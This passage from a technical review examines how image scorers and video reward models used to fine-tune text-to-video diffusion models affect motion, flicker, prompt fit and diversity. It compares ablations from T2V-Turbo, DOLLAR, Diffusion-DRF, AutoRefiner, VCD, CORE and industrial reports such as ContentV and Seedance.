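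The other five faults are visible in a single frame. A panda sits on its surfboard instead of standing, there are two vases instead of one, and a dog that should be happy doesn't look it. A raccoon fails to play its guitar, and a squirrel seems to hold its burger instead of doing what the prompt asked. An image scorer given the prompt could in principle have caught all five, so they point to HPSv2.1's weakness at judging prompt fit more than to its inability to measure change over time. Li and colleagues chose the eight clips to illustrate the benefit of the video reward, so the clips cannot show how often either kind of fault occurs.

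### What the video reward repaired

With VideoCrafter2, adding the video reward to the image reward barely changed steadiness. The flickering score went from 97.50 to 97.48 and smoothness from 97.29 to 97.34. But the videos matched their prompts better, with VBench's semantic score rising from 71.70 to 74.76.

This is expected because InternVideo2, which supplied the reward, was trained to match videos with text, not to detect flicker. It can help distinguish a motorcycle that accelerates from one that rolls backwards if the prompt describes the difference, but prompts seldom specify constant light. When Li and colleagues replaced it with ViCLIP, another video-text model, the flickering score was about 98, with slightly less motion.

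With ModelScopeT2V, where ViCLIP supplied the video reward, the recovery was much larger. Dynamic degree rose from 38.33 to 66.39, the teacher's value, and the colour score rose from 76.45 to 89.67. Steadiness did not improve here either, and subject consistency fell from 97.64 to 94.82 as motion increased.

The effect of a video reward on motion was also inconsistent. On its own, it cut dynamic degree from 42.50 to 25.00 with VideoCrafter2, but it restored lost motion with ModelScopeT2V, raising dynamic degree from 46.11 to 55.00.

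### A sharper baseline in T2V-Turbo-v2

The follow-up, *T2V-Turbo-v2* (Li, Long and colleagues, 2024), again distils VideoCrafter2 but changes much of the setup. Training updates all the student's weights instead of LoRA matrices, HPSv2.1 scores two frames per video instead of six, and the student generates in 16 steps. Half the clips come from WebVid-10M, which has clips of mixed quality and short captions, and half from VidGen-1M, which has better-looking clips and long captions.

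The teacher also receives "motion guidance". While the latent is still very noisy, an extra term moves the teacher's estimate towards the motion of the training clip, as recorded in the temporal attention layers. The student learns this guidance through the distillation loss.

Li and colleagues tested all eight combinations of three rewards: HPSv2.1, a CLIP score for the match between frame and prompt, and InternVideo2. HPSv2.1 alone raised the VBench total only from 79.02 to 79.07, while all three together raised it to 83.52. They conclude that a diverse set of rewards matters, and that how much each one helps depends on the training data, since HPSv2.1 had helped so much in the first T2V-Turbo.

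The scores on the separate dimensions show why the total did not change. Each row of this table compares two runs that differ only in whether the reward included HPSv2.1.

| Other rewards | Temporal flickering | Motion smoothness | Dynamic degree | Image quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.00 → 95.22 | 97.35 → 95.01 | 76.39 → 81.39 | 67.84 → 73.85 | 79.02 → 79.07 |
| CLIP | 96.49 → 95.82 | 97.87 → 97.34 | 76.94 → 60.56 | 67.73 → 71.75 | 80.65 → 81.24 |
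| InternVideo2 | 96.66 → 97.33 | 97.30 → 97.03 | 57.50 → 58.61 | 70.89 → 71.26 | 81.37 → 82.02 |
| CLIP and InternVideo2 | 97.94 → 97.35 | 98.15 → 97.07 | 66.67 → 90.00 | 68.24 → 71.78 | 82.04 → 83.52 |

Using HPSv2.1 as the only reward made the frames clearly better but the video clearly less steady, and this run scored lowest of all eight on flickering and smoothness. VBench rescales each dimension before combining them, so losses of about two points on the steadiness measures cancelled larger gains on other dimensions. A developer looking only at the total score would have concluded that the reward had no effect.

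This comparison is better evidence than the one in the first paper because blur explains much less of the difference. The unrewarded student already had an image quality of 67.84, slightly above the teacher's. HPSv2.1 raised that by 6 points, compared with 20 in T2V-Turbo, yet smoothness fell by 2.3 points instead of 1.6. The reward may also have improved the total score so little because the baseline left little to sharpen. Something similar may have happened with still images in the Janus-Pro experiments described earlier, where a preference reward improved the small model's realism but reduced the large model's.

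The two papers contain eight pairs of runs that differ only in the HPSv2.1 reward. With the reward, motion smoothness fell in all eight pairs, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and the flickering score fell in seven. Six of the pairs share VideoCrafter2 as the teacher, so the eight pairs are not independent tests. Even so, it would be surprising if random differences between single runs were this consistent.

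More motion cannot fully explain the pattern either. Faster movement does make frames differ more, and dynamic degree rose in six of the eight pairs, which goes against the idea that image scorers generally favour stillness. But smoothness also fell in the two pairs where motion decreased. The student with all three rewards had the most motion in the table, yet it was about two points steadier on both measures than the student with HPSv2.1 alone.

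Unlike in the first T2V-Turbo, adding other rewards restored most of the lost steadiness. This may not have come from comparing frames, since CLIP also scores single images, and adding it to HPSv2.1 raised smoothness from 95.01 to 97.34. CLIP may have pulled the student away from whatever HPSv2.1 favoured, or smoothness may have risen because motion dropped sharply in that run.

The training data mattered about as much as the rewards. Without motion guidance, adding the three rewards raised the flickering score from 96.58 to 98.13 when all clips came from WebVid, but lowered it from 97.95 to 95.03 when they all came from VidGen. The motion score fell from 84.72 to 48.89 with WebVid and rose from 78.33 to 93.61 with VidGen. The two scores moved in opposite directions in all five data sets for which Li and colleagues report both, so a change in the flickering score means little without the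 change in motion.

### Distillation as a restraint

VidGen's captions are long, but HPSv2.1 and CLIP accept at most 77 tokens of a prompt and InternVideo2 only 40, so the end of a long caption is cut off for all three rewards. To avoid this, Li and colleagues tried learning picture quality from VidGen through the distillation loss and applying the rewards only to WebVid, which has short captions. This distorted the colours, as in their examples of an astronaut on a horse and Darth Vader surfing.

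They conclude from the distorted colours that the distillation loss is an "essential regularizer" against over-optimization. They suspect that the two collections' prompts differ too much for distillation on one to restrain the student on the other. They then kept the rewards on WebVid but applied the distillation loss to both collections, which became their standard recipe. A third version, with both losses on both collections, also worked but followed prompts less well, with a semantic score of 74.49 instead of 78.33.

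A small calculation shows how such a restraint could work, and why it is weaker than it seems. Suppose the reward favours redder pictures. Let $b_j$ be the extra redness in the student's prediction from the $j$-th noise level, counted up from the clean end, where $b_0=0$. The distillation loss compares each prediction only with the one a level below. For a squared distance, it pulls $b_j$ back with a force $h\,(b_j-b_{j-1})$, where $h$ measures how strictly the loss applies to the prompt in question. The reward pushes with a force $\beta g$, where $g$ is the slope of the score. The two balance when

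$$b_j-b_{j-1}=\frac{\beta g}{h},\qquad\text{so}\qquad b_j=j\,\frac{\beta g}{h}$$

The redness accumulates along the chain. With 1,000 noise levels and T2V-Turbo's spacing of 20, the chain has 50 links, so the prediction from pure noise can be 50 times as red as a single link would allow. A loss that compared the student's result directly with the teacher's would prevent this accumulation. The calculation assumes that the slope $g$ is constant, but with a real scorer it would shrink or change sign at some point.

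The formula also fits the distorted colours. If the distillation loss never includes clips with short captions, $h$ is small for those prompts, so the shift is large. But $h$ can't be zero, because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt.

The experiment supports Li and colleagues' conclusion without proving it. They report no distortion when both losses used VidGen alone or WebVid alone, which suggests that the mismatch caused the distortion, not either dataset. But they did not vary the weight of the distillation loss or train without it, and they show the distortion in sample frames without measuring it. The result also can't be attributed to the image scorer alone, because they trained the student with rewards from CLIP and InternVideo2 as well.

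### DOLLAR's stronger restraint

Ding and colleagues distilled a variant of CogVideoX, a large diffusion transformer, into a student that generates 128 frames in four steps. They combined the consistency loss with a second loss, variational score distillation, which minimises the divergence $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$ between the student's videos and the teacher's. The same divergence is the penalty in the ideal tuning problem described earlier, and it has no chain along which small shifts can add up.

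Ding and colleagues used HPSv2 and PickScore as rewards. Backpropagating through either scorer for all 128 frames would take more than 90 GB of memory. They therefore trained a small network to predict the score directly from the latent, and kept updating it on the student's latest output. The network has about 763,000 parameters, compared with 632 million for the scorer. The reward is the network's average prediction over the slices of the latent, so it still doesn't depend on their order.

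The rewarded samples shown in *DOLLAR* differ substantially from the training clips in lighting and colour, although in theory this reward should have changed very little. HPSv2 scores in the paper average about 0.27, and the reward has a weight of 1. In the ideal solution, a video that scores 0.03 higher than another would therefore become only 3% more likely relative to it. But the loss only estimates the divergence, using noised samples, and training for up to 40,000 steps may not end near the ideal solution, so including a divergence in the formula does not guarantee that the student stays close to its teacher.

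The table compares six students. "Score" stands for variational score distillation and "consistency" for the consistency loss.

| Distillation losses | Image reward | Temporal flickering | Motion smoothness | Dynamic degree | Image quality | Semantic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | None | 95.79 | 97.48 | 58.61 | 68.21 | 76.61 |
| Score | PickScore | 95.85 | 97.30 | 94.44 | 68.49 | 72.51 |
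| Score | HPSv2 | 96.80 | 97.39 | 85.56 | 67.35 | 75.67 |
| Score and consistency | None | 96.48 | 98.04 | 90.28 | 65.24 | 74.58 |
| Score and consistency | PickScore | 96.30 | 97.76 | 75.83 | 69.40 | 77.90 |
| Score and consistency | HPSv2 | 97.48 | 98.59 | 81.67 | 65.61 | 77.51 |

The loss of steadiness in the T2V-Turbo papers does not recur here. HPSv2 raised the flickering score by a point in both of its comparisons, and PickScore changed it by less than 0.2. Smoothness fell slightly in three of the four comparisons and rose in the fourth.

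Several differences could account for this, though no experiment separates their effects. The encoder packs 16 frames into five latent slices, so neighbouring frames share much of their content. The small reward network also shrinks each slice to a coarse grid before scoring it, so its gradient probably can't add separate fine texture to each frame. The divergence may also restrain the student better than the consistency loss alone did in T2V-Turbo.

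The motion scores mainly show how much single runs can vary. Without the consistency loss, the unrewarded student scored 58.61, which looks like an outlier because the same loss gave 86.39 for a one-step student and 93.33 for a two-step one. Compared with that 58.61, both rewards appear to increase motion enormously. With the consistency loss, both rewards reduced motion.

Adding the consistency loss to a rewarded student made it steadier and better at following prompts. With PickScore, the semantic score rose from 72.51 to 77.90, and the reward rose slightly, from 0.207 to 0.210. Since the reward did not fall, the weaker prompt following without this loss seems to have been a side effect rather than a way to raise the reward.

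That side effect was much worse with short prompts such as "a bus". For these, training with PickScore cut the semantic score from 76.67 to 60.04 in students without the consistency loss, and the requested object appeared in 57% of videos instead of 93%. Training with HPSv2 lowered the semantic score only to 75.08. PickScore takes the prompt as an input, so using a prompt-aware scorer evidently does not guarantee that the generator will keep following prompts. The method used to train on the reward also mattered. On long prompts, a student trained with the policy-gradient method DDPO reached the same PickScore value, 0.207, and kept a semantic score of 77.26.

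Human raters noticed motion problems that VBench scores did not reflect. Ding and colleagues report that PickScore improved visual quality but probably made motion worse, whereas HPSv2 improved both. Raters preferred the teacher to the complete PickScore student for motion, prompt fit and overall, even though the student had a higher VBench total (82.37 against 80.25). According to the supplement, people rejected videos with slightly distorted shapes or unnatural movement, while VBench scores depended more on colour, lighting and picture quality. The complete HPSv2 student did better, and raters preferred it to the teacher overall in 51.1% of comparisons, excluding ties.

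Ding and colleagues also tried VBench's dynamic degree as the reward. The score rose to 0.97, well above the training clips' average of 0.75, but the videos filled with drifting noise, which optical flow registered as movement. A video reward can therefore fail as badly as an image scorer. Some of the rise in dynamic degree that accompanied HPSv2.1 in the T2V-Turbo papers could also be shimmering texture rather than real motion.

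Over-optimization sometimes began within a few hundred steps, which Ding and colleagues attribute partly to small batches in their supplement. Lowering the learning rate or the reward weight slowed training but didn't solve the problem, so they selected checkpoints from before over-optimization began. They suspect that distillation losses alone are not enough to prevent it, and suggest adding an explicit penalty for departing from the teacher or using the noise schedule that Domingo-Enrich and colleagues designed to make reward fine-tuning converge to the ideal solution.

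## Comparisons between frame rewards and other rewards

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 each train one video model under different rewards, or under one reward with different methods, and track the results. In the most direct of these tests, training on an image scorer caused sooner and more severe damage than training on a video reward, though mostly to the variety and style of the videos. The video rewards in this and other tests also failed, often leaving the videos with almost no motion. Each paper that proposes a method reports that its own method performs best.

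### PickScore and a learned video reward

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) starts from the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 and generates 49-frame videos at 512 by 288 pixels. One run trained the model on PickScore and another on VideoAlign, the video reward called VideoReward earlier. VideoAlign was trained on human judgements of videos and gives separate scores for visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt. Both runs used direct reward backpropagation and took prompts from the same set of about 5,000 captions.

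With PickScore, the model got worse early in training and fell far below its starting point. With VideoAlign, it improved at first and then gradually declined. The researchers measured this by the overall score on VBench-2.0, a successor to VBench whose 1,013 prompts test harder things, such as physics and complex instructions. The table shows the best checkpoint from each run, with the researchers' own rewards, described below, in the last two rows.

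| Reward | Overall | Creativity | Physics | Motion rationality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.99 | 53.79 | 48.40 | 37.36 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 49.62 | 35.97 | 51.13 | 36.78 | 29.5 |
| VideoAlign | 53.55 | 49.64 | 54.26 | 37.93 | 52.4 |
| One yes-or-no question | 53.70 | 52.70 | 55.61 | 36.21 | Not given |
| Many questions with explanations | 55.38 | 54.58 | 56.85 | 40.23 | 64.4 |

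Even the best PickScore checkpoint scores 3.4 points below the untuned model. Every run starts at 52.99, so most of this drop must have happened before the first tested checkpoint.

The overall score is the mean of the scores in five areas, and it fell only because creativity fell. The mean of the other four rose under PickScore, from 52.8 to 53.0. Diversity, or how much the generated videos differ from one another, halved. The researchers also saw styles that were not in the prompts. These changes resemble the drift in still-image generators more than a breakdown of motion.

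Motion rationality, a test of whether movements make sense, hardly changed. The published values fit a test of 174 videos, in which case the model tuned with PickScore and the untuned model differ by one video. VBench-2.0 does not measure flicker or dynamic degree, so PickScore may have made the videos flicker more or move less without affecting these scores.

Each baseline had only one training run. Three runs of the researchers' method had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, so if the baselines vary about as much, the drop under PickScore is far too large to be due to chance. VideoAlign's gain of 0.56 is much less certain.

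A smaller test trained the model for 100 steps on a single prompt that the untuned model handled badly. With either PickScore or VideoAlign as the reward, the style shifted markedly or the picture became distorted, and the video still didn't match the prompt. The evidence is a few sample frames.

### Questions for a vision-language model

The researchers suspect that turning a general model into a narrow scorer weakens its understanding of video, so that it comes to rely on superficial cues. They therefore use Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and leave its weights frozen. Training works as follows:

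1. A language model lists the people, objects and actions in a caption and turns them into questions about the match with the prompt, physical plausibility and visual quality.
2. Qwen2.5-VL writes a reference answer to each question, which consists of a yes and a short explanation. Each caption comes with a real video, and the researchers keep only captions for which every reference answer is yes.
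3. The generator makes a new video from the caption. Qwen2.5-VL receives ten of its frames and, for the questions about physics and visual quality, ten frames of the real video as well.
4. Training makes the stored answer more probable, word by word.

If $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the tokens of the stored answer to question $q$ about video $x$, the loss for that question is

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\,(y_t\mid x,\,q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

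Qwen2.5-VL is always given the correct earlier words of the answer, so a mistake on one word doesn't carry over to the next. Suppose the prompt specifies two dogs and the generator draws one. Qwen2.5-VL then assigns a low probability to an answer that begins "yes" and describes two dogs, so the loss is high. The gradient of the loss passes back through Qwen2.5-VL to the pixels of the ten frames, then follows the same path as in VADER, except that it goes through the last four denoising steps instead of one.

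Qwen2.5-VL processes the ten frames together, so the correction for one frame can depend on the others, which is impossible with an average of frame scores. But the ten frames are about five frames apart, so brightness could still flicker between them undetected.

The researchers blurred, froze or added noise to small parts of 200 clips to check whether the gradient concentrates on real faults. The damaged parts filled about 10% of each video and received 25% of the gradient, compared with about 13% when the target was only a yes or no. VideoAlign's gradients look diffuse and misplaced in the sample heatmaps, but the numerical test does not include VideoAlign or PickScore.

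The number of frames made a large difference. Training with only two, four or six frames left the model worse than no training (50.83, 51.45 and 52.19 overall). The score reached 54.80 with eight frames and 55.38 with ten. From two frames to ten, creativity rose by 6.2 points and common sense by 8.9, but physics rose by only 2.7, so spreading the gradient over more of the video may have helped as much as showing the critic more movement.

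The gain also depended on real videos that matched the captions. The score was 53.15 without real videos, slightly below VideoAlign's, and 53.06 with real videos that belonged to other captions. PickScore and VideoAlign used no reference videos, so the winning method had more information as well as a different kind of critic. Its best checkpoint also came later, at step 1,500 compared with step 500 for VideoAlign, and took about three times as much computing time.

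Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning methods lists Diffusion-DRF among the remedies for reward hacking. Diffusion-DRF delays the problem, but the model tuned with it also collapsed after about 3,000 steps. Training on any one of the three groups of questions alone was worse than not fine-tuning at all. In a narrow human study, sixteen people judged fit to the prompt and preferred the tuned model in 29% of comparisons and the untuned one in 17%, with ties in the rest. The study did not compare the tuned model with the PickScore or VideoAlign versions.

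### One reward mixture and three ways to train on it

*AutoRefiner* (Yu, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2025) keeps the reward fixed and changes what training can adjust. Its base model is Self-Forcing, a fast, autoregressive version of the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1. Self-Forcing generates 81 frames in seven consecutive chunks, each based on the chunks before it. Each chunk takes four denoising steps, and the sampler adds fresh noise between steps.

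The reward is the mixture from T2V-Turbo-v2. HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore each score two random frames. InternVideo2, the video reward, receives four frames spaced ten apart. The weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.25. Training lasted 1,000 iterations with a batch size of 48.

One baseline fine-tunes the generator with LoRA. A second, the initial-noise refiner, keeps the generator fixed and trains a network to adjust each chunk's starting noise. AutoRefiner, the proposed method, instead adjusts the noise added between denoising steps, and its network also takes as input the finished chunks and the latest estimate of the current one. The table's last column gives the perceptual difference between frames five apart, measured with the image-comparison network LPIPS, where higher values mean more change.

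| Method | Image quality | Aesthetic quality | Dynamic degree | Change over five frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing, untuned | 69.24 | 65.78 | 69.44 | 0.136 |
| Best of five starting noises | 68.76 | 66.03 | 63.89 | Not given |
| LoRA | 74.52 | 67.30 | 0.00 | 0.049 |
| Initial-noise refiner | 70.76 | 66.04 | 30.56 | 0.065 |
| AutoRefiner | 70.89 | 66.26 | 79.17 | 0.176 |

LoRA produced the highest frame quality and the least motion. None of its videos passed VBench's motion threshold, and their textures looked cartoonish. The initial-noise refiner reduced the number of moving videos by more than half and left grid patterns in the picture. The frames still changed over time in both cases, since the last column remains above zero.

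Yu and colleagues suggest that the starting noise largely determines how much a chunk moves. If so, a refiner can raise the reward by choosing noise that makes the new chunk repeat the last one, because still frames have little motion blur and score well. This is a conjecture, but it fits the earlier argument about blur. A refiner that acts only between steps has less control over broad motion, which may be why AutoRefiner avoided this shortcut.

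The AutoRefiner experiment can't show how much frame rewards contributed to the stillness, because every trained model also had a video reward, InternVideo2, in its mixture. InternVideo2 may have contributed, since it also reduced motion when it was the only reward in the first T2V-Turbo study. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) provides separate evidence against image scorers, describing a drift towards still video under HPSv3.

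The reward alone doesn't determine the outcome. The same mixture led to a dynamic degree of 0, 31 or 79, depending on the method, and the corresponding mixture in T2V-Turbo-v2 left it at 90. Using the same scores to choose the best of five starting noises for each chunk, with no training, lost only four moving videos out of 72. The methods also differed in their restraints, since both refiners were penalized for changing the noise too much and the paper describes no comparable penalty for LoRA.

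Yu and colleagues also trained the three versions without any of these scorers, using a loss that brings the generator's videos closer to those of a larger Wan2.1 model. LoRA then raised dynamic degree to 95.83, so LoRA itself did not cause the stillness. But the flickering score fell from 99.11 to 95.43, so the average pixel change between neighbouring frames grew about fivefold. Some of that is extra motion, and the learning rate was five times as high as in the reward runs. Still, this loss of steadiness, without any image scorer, was larger than any that HPSv2.1 caused in the T2V-Turbo comparisons.

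### Distance from the input picture

Image-to-video models animate a given picture, which provides a fixed point of comparison that text-to-video models lack. *Video Consistency Distance* bases its reward on this picture, training the model to minimise the distance (VCD) between the input picture $x_1$, which serves as the first frame, and a randomly drawn later frame $x_i$.

Comparing pixels directly would punish every movement. VCD instead passes both images through the early layers of VGG19, an older image-recognition network, and applies a Fourier transform to the resulting feature maps. The transform describes a map as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). If a pattern $s$ in a row of $n$ values shifts by $d$ places and wraps around at the edge, its transform $\hat s$ changes to

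$$\hat s_{d}(k)=e^{-2\pi i k d/n}\,\hat s(k),\qquad\text{so}\qquad |\hat s_{d}(k)|=|\hat s(k)|$$

The amplitudes are the same before and after the shift, so this movement adds nothing to the distance. If a more intense colour makes the features 20% stronger, every amplitude rises by 20% and the distance grows.

Phases do change when something moves. VCD therefore ignores which wave each value belongs to and compares the two collections as a whole, using the Wasserstein distance. For two lists of $m$ numbers, this is the average gap after sorting both:

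$$W(a,b)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|a_{(j)}-b_{(j)}\right|$$

With $A$ for the amplitudes and $P$ for the phases, the complete measure for a video of $N$ frames is

$$\mathrm{VCD}(x_1,x_i)=\frac{N-i+1}{N}\Big[W(A_1,A_i)+W(P_1,P_i)\Big]$$

The factor in front falls from 0.98 for the second frame of a 51-frame video to 0.02 for the last, so later frames can depart further from the picture. Real movement fits the derivation only approximately, because a subject usually moves against a still background.

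VCD limits how much two generated frames can differ, although it never compares them directly. Leaving aside the weights, if two frames are each within a distance $e$ of the input picture, they can be at most $2e$ apart by the same measure. An average of aesthetic scores sets no such limit. However, VCD also favors stillness, since a video that repeats the input picture in every frame has a VCD of zero.

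The paper tests VCD against VADER with the V-JEPA reward, the version of VADER meant to improve consistency. Open-Sora and the 1.3-billion-parameter image-to-video version of Wan2.1 were fine-tuned, with 100 training examples used for the tests below. Each run took less than two days.

| Model and reward | Match with input subject | Subject consistency | Temporal flickering | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
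| Open-Sora, untuned | 94.25 | 96.27 | 98.98 | 26.59 |
| Open-Sora, V-JEPA | 92.81 | 93.83 | 98.48 | 29.92 |
| Open-Sora, VCD | 95.22 | 97.94 | 99.21 | 17.56 |
| Wan2.1, untuned | 97.94 | 96.40 | 97.90 | 43.82 |
| Wan2.1, V-JEPA | 97.93 | 96.39 | 97.88 | 44.47 |
| Wan2.1, VCD | 98.20 | 97.12 | 98.18 | 39.27 |

VCD improved consistency and steadiness on both models but reduced motion on both. The number of Open-Sora videos with motion fell by about a third, and the model followed instructions about camera movement less often (24.64 against 33.79), so part of the gain in consistency probably comes from the reduced motion. The 15 human evaluators still judged the motion of the VCD versions at least as natural as that of the untuned models. They also preferred VCD for consistency, which the study defined as faithfulness to the input picture, the same property that VCD rewards.

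On Wan2.1, the V-JEPA reward had almost no effect, changing no score in the table by more than 0.65. This makes it a weak baseline, and the Wan2.1 result is in effect a comparison with the untuned model.

Tests of VCD's individual parts are more informative. Open-Sora's dynamic degree fell to zero when the researchers replaced the Wasserstein distance with a value-by-value comparison, and to 2.11 when they removed the Fourier transform. The measure itself evidently has to allow for movement.

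In another test, using the amplitudes alone raised the match with the input subject to 95.67, higher than with full VCD. But the flickering score dropped from 98.98 to 97.76, meaning that neighbouring frames differed more from each other.

Image scorers play only a small part in this paper. The researchers tried HPS, PickScore and the LAION predictor in preliminary runs and found that the frames departed drastically from the input picture. They show sample frames but leave these rewards out of the measured comparison. The frames fit the paper's argument that such rewards work against fidelity to the picture, but the researchers don't report how much each scorer reduced consistency.

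### Video rewards get exploited too

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1 with a fixed video reward model, which had been trained on pairs of videos in which one was preferred. Like the motion scorer of Mi and colleagues, the reward model uses the generator's early layers to rate noisy latents without decoding them. An ordinary training loss on existing videos limited how far the generator changed during tuning.

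| Training step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Image quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The reward rose steadily while the number of clearly moving videos fell from 49 to 20 out of 72. Subject consistency improved only because the videos moved less. Without the ordinary training loss, the collapse was much faster: the videos blurred by step 15 and had grid patterns by step 24, even though the reward had climbed to about 0.95.

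Su and colleagues attribute this to the generator's videos moving outside the scorer's training data, where the scorer gives uniformly high scores. At step 1,000, generated latents scored 0.781 on average and real ones 0.540. The explanation does not depend on whether a reward is computed from one frame or many.

CORE keeps retraining the scorer on the generator's latest videos. With retraining alone, dynamic degree rose to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate, and then fell below 20. CORE therefore also gives the generator no extra reward for scoring higher than a matched real video, and requires its internal features to stay close to that video's. With these restraints, dynamic degree was 86.72 and subject consistency was 92.89 after 600 steps.

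The decline under the fixed reward appears in both sets of results, but its exact size is less certain. At step 500, one table gives the fixed-reward model a dynamic degree of 54.17 and an image quality of 67.07, while another gives 67.06 and 60.01. The decline is mainly in motion in the first table and mainly in image quality in the second. CORE's image quality also varies, from 64.40 in the main table to about 61 for the two full versions in the appendix at the same step.

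VideoAlign has similar problems outside the Diffusion-DRF experiment. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), which introduced it, warns that VideoAlign's scores can stay high while people see a marked drop in quality. The paper attributes this to the reward being differentiable, which lets training exploit its gradient.

That can't be the only cause. In *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2025) used VideoAlign with DanceGRPO, a policy-gradient method that needs no gradient from the scorer. After 220 steps on the small Wan2.1, the VBench total had fallen from 79.58 to 79.46, and aesthetic quality from 60.92 to 58.99. With a 72-billion-parameter vision-language model as the judge, the total rose only to 79.72. The scores within each group of videos also became more alike during training, which worsens GRPO's tendency to magnify small differences.

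Li and colleagues describe how a generator can satisfy an overly strong motion reward with rapid flicker or a shaking camera, which is the opposite of the usual complaint about image scorers. Ding and colleagues saw something similar when they rewarded dynamic degree directly. Their method, TaRoS, gives more weight to the parts of the reward that still separate the videos in a group, and it reached 80.56 with the large judge.

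More often, exploiting the reward produces videos with little motion. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, found that rewards for preference and visual quality can favour nearly static videos. They added a reward that tracks motion, which raised both dynamic degree and the VBench total. Such a reward needs its own check that the added motion is real, rather than the flicker and camera shake that Li and colleagues describe.

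### How much the comparisons settle

Only *Diffusion-DRF* compares an image scorer alone with a video reward alone on the same model. The image scorer did clearly worse, but the comparison covers only one scorer and one base model, with one run with each reward, and the measured damage was to creativity, not motion. The T2V-Turbo ablations are better evidence about steadiness from frame to frame.

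Video rewards can also fail early, so image scorers don't necessarily fail first. The fixed video reward in *CORE* ruined the videos within 24 updates when nothing restrained it, whereas VideoAlign, also a video reward, was still helping at step 500 in *Diffusion-DRF*. Learning rates, batch sizes and restraints differ so much between papers that step counts are weak evidence of which kind of reward is safer.

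Researchers who propose a method have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune its rivals. That doesn't make their results false, but it weakens their rankings more than their reports of failure. The most credible findings here are therefore those that don't favor the winning method, such as Diffusion-DRF's collapse after 3,000 steps, its dependence on matched real videos, and VCD's loss of motion. These findings suggest that even a reward that reads several frames can fail, because a fixed scorer is reliable only near the videos it learned from and training moves the generator away from them. An average of frame scores also ignores frame order, even before training moves the generator.

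## How large video systems use frame scorers

Most of the comparisons between rewards used small models, such as the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. Companies that train larger systems also use frame scorers, and some explain how in technical reports. These reports are weaker evidence than an experiment because they describe the companies' choices but seldom describe failed runs or compare two models that differ in a single reward.

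### ContentV scores only the first frame

In *ContentV*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe an 8-billion-parameter video model they built at ByteDance from an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. In the last training stage, they used direct reward backpropagation with MPS, an image scorer based on CLIP. They applied MPS only to the first frame of each generated video.

Decoding only the first frame saves memory. The encoder gives that frame its own slice of the latent and packs later frames four to a slice. It is also causal, meaning that no frame depends on later ones, so the decoder can turn the first slice into a picture without the rest. (ContentV still decodes one frame, although Mi and colleagues write that it bypasses the decoder.) Lin and colleagues save more by generating 29 frames per training video instead of 125, or just over one second instead of five.

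The gradient reaches more of the generation process than it did in InstructVideo or VADER's main experiments. Let $u$ be the first slice of the finished latent, $u_0$ its starting noise, and $v_i$ the direction that the network predicts for this slice at step $i$ of $N$. With equal steps,

$$u = u_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

Lin and colleagues pick a random set $K$ of steps and treat the network's input at each of them as a constant. The gradient of the score $r$ is then

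$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in K}\left(\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial r}{\partial u}$$

The formula weights every selected step equally, including the early ones that determine the layout, but it contains only the predictions for the first slice. The other frames change because the network uses the same parameters for them, and the reward does not measure whether they change in the same way.

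When the reward scores only the first frame, a video that freezes there gets the same reward as one that keeps moving, so the reward doesn't favour stillness, whereas an average of frame scores can rise when a video repeats its best frame. But later frames can get worse without lowering the first-frame reward. Mi and colleagues similarly argue that optimising only the first frame gives up judging the video as a whole. What ContentV learned from one-second clips must also transfer to five-second ones.

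On an experimental version of the model, this stage raised VideoAlign's visual quality score from −0.21 to 0.30 and its motion quality score from 0.24 to 0.43. Videos can still lose motion when the motion quality score improves. In *GraftOOD* (2026), that score rose during training while dynamic degree fell. Lin and colleagues don't report dynamic degree before and after the stage. Their finished model has a dynamic degree of 83.05 on long prompts, between HunyuanVideo at 70.83 and the large Wan2.1 at 94.26, so the first-frame reward did not make its videos static.

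ContentV is also a rare case of developers replacing a video reward with an image scorer. Lin and colleagues first trained on VideoAlign, and its scores rose steadily while the videos looked no better. They attribute this to a bias towards following the prompt literally. They report no run that applied MPS to more frames, so they may have chosen the first frame simply to save compute.

They were more cautious about frame scorers when selecting videos for the previous training stage. An aesthetic predictor trained on LAION's images strongly favoured high colour contrast, so they trained a replacement that scores whole videos. They then kept only clips in the top tenth for both aesthetics and motion.

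### Key frames in Seedance

ByteDance's commercial model Seedance uses three reward models, one of which scores individual frames. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) describes it as an aesthetic model applied to key frames, on the grounds that a video's aesthetics come mainly from them. The second model covers prompt fit and structural stability. The third rewards motion, to reduce artefacts and make movement larger and livelier, which counters any drift towards stillness.

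How the developers collected preferences may also limit reward hacking. Annotators picked the best and worst videos for one quality at a time, but the best video could not be inferior in the other qualities. A beautiful, lifeless clip should therefore not have counted as better than a lively one. The aesthetic model also learned from video frames, which probably contain more blur and awkward mid-movement poses than ordinary photographs. Finally, the developers alternated between training the generator and the reward models over several rounds, much as CORE retrains its scorer.

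They maximised the combined rewards directly and found this more effective than GRPO and two other methods, but they publish no numbers for the comparison. They also don't explain how many key frames they score, how they choose them, or how much weight the aesthetic reward has. Their training curves show every reward rising, which would also happen if training exploited one of the rewards.

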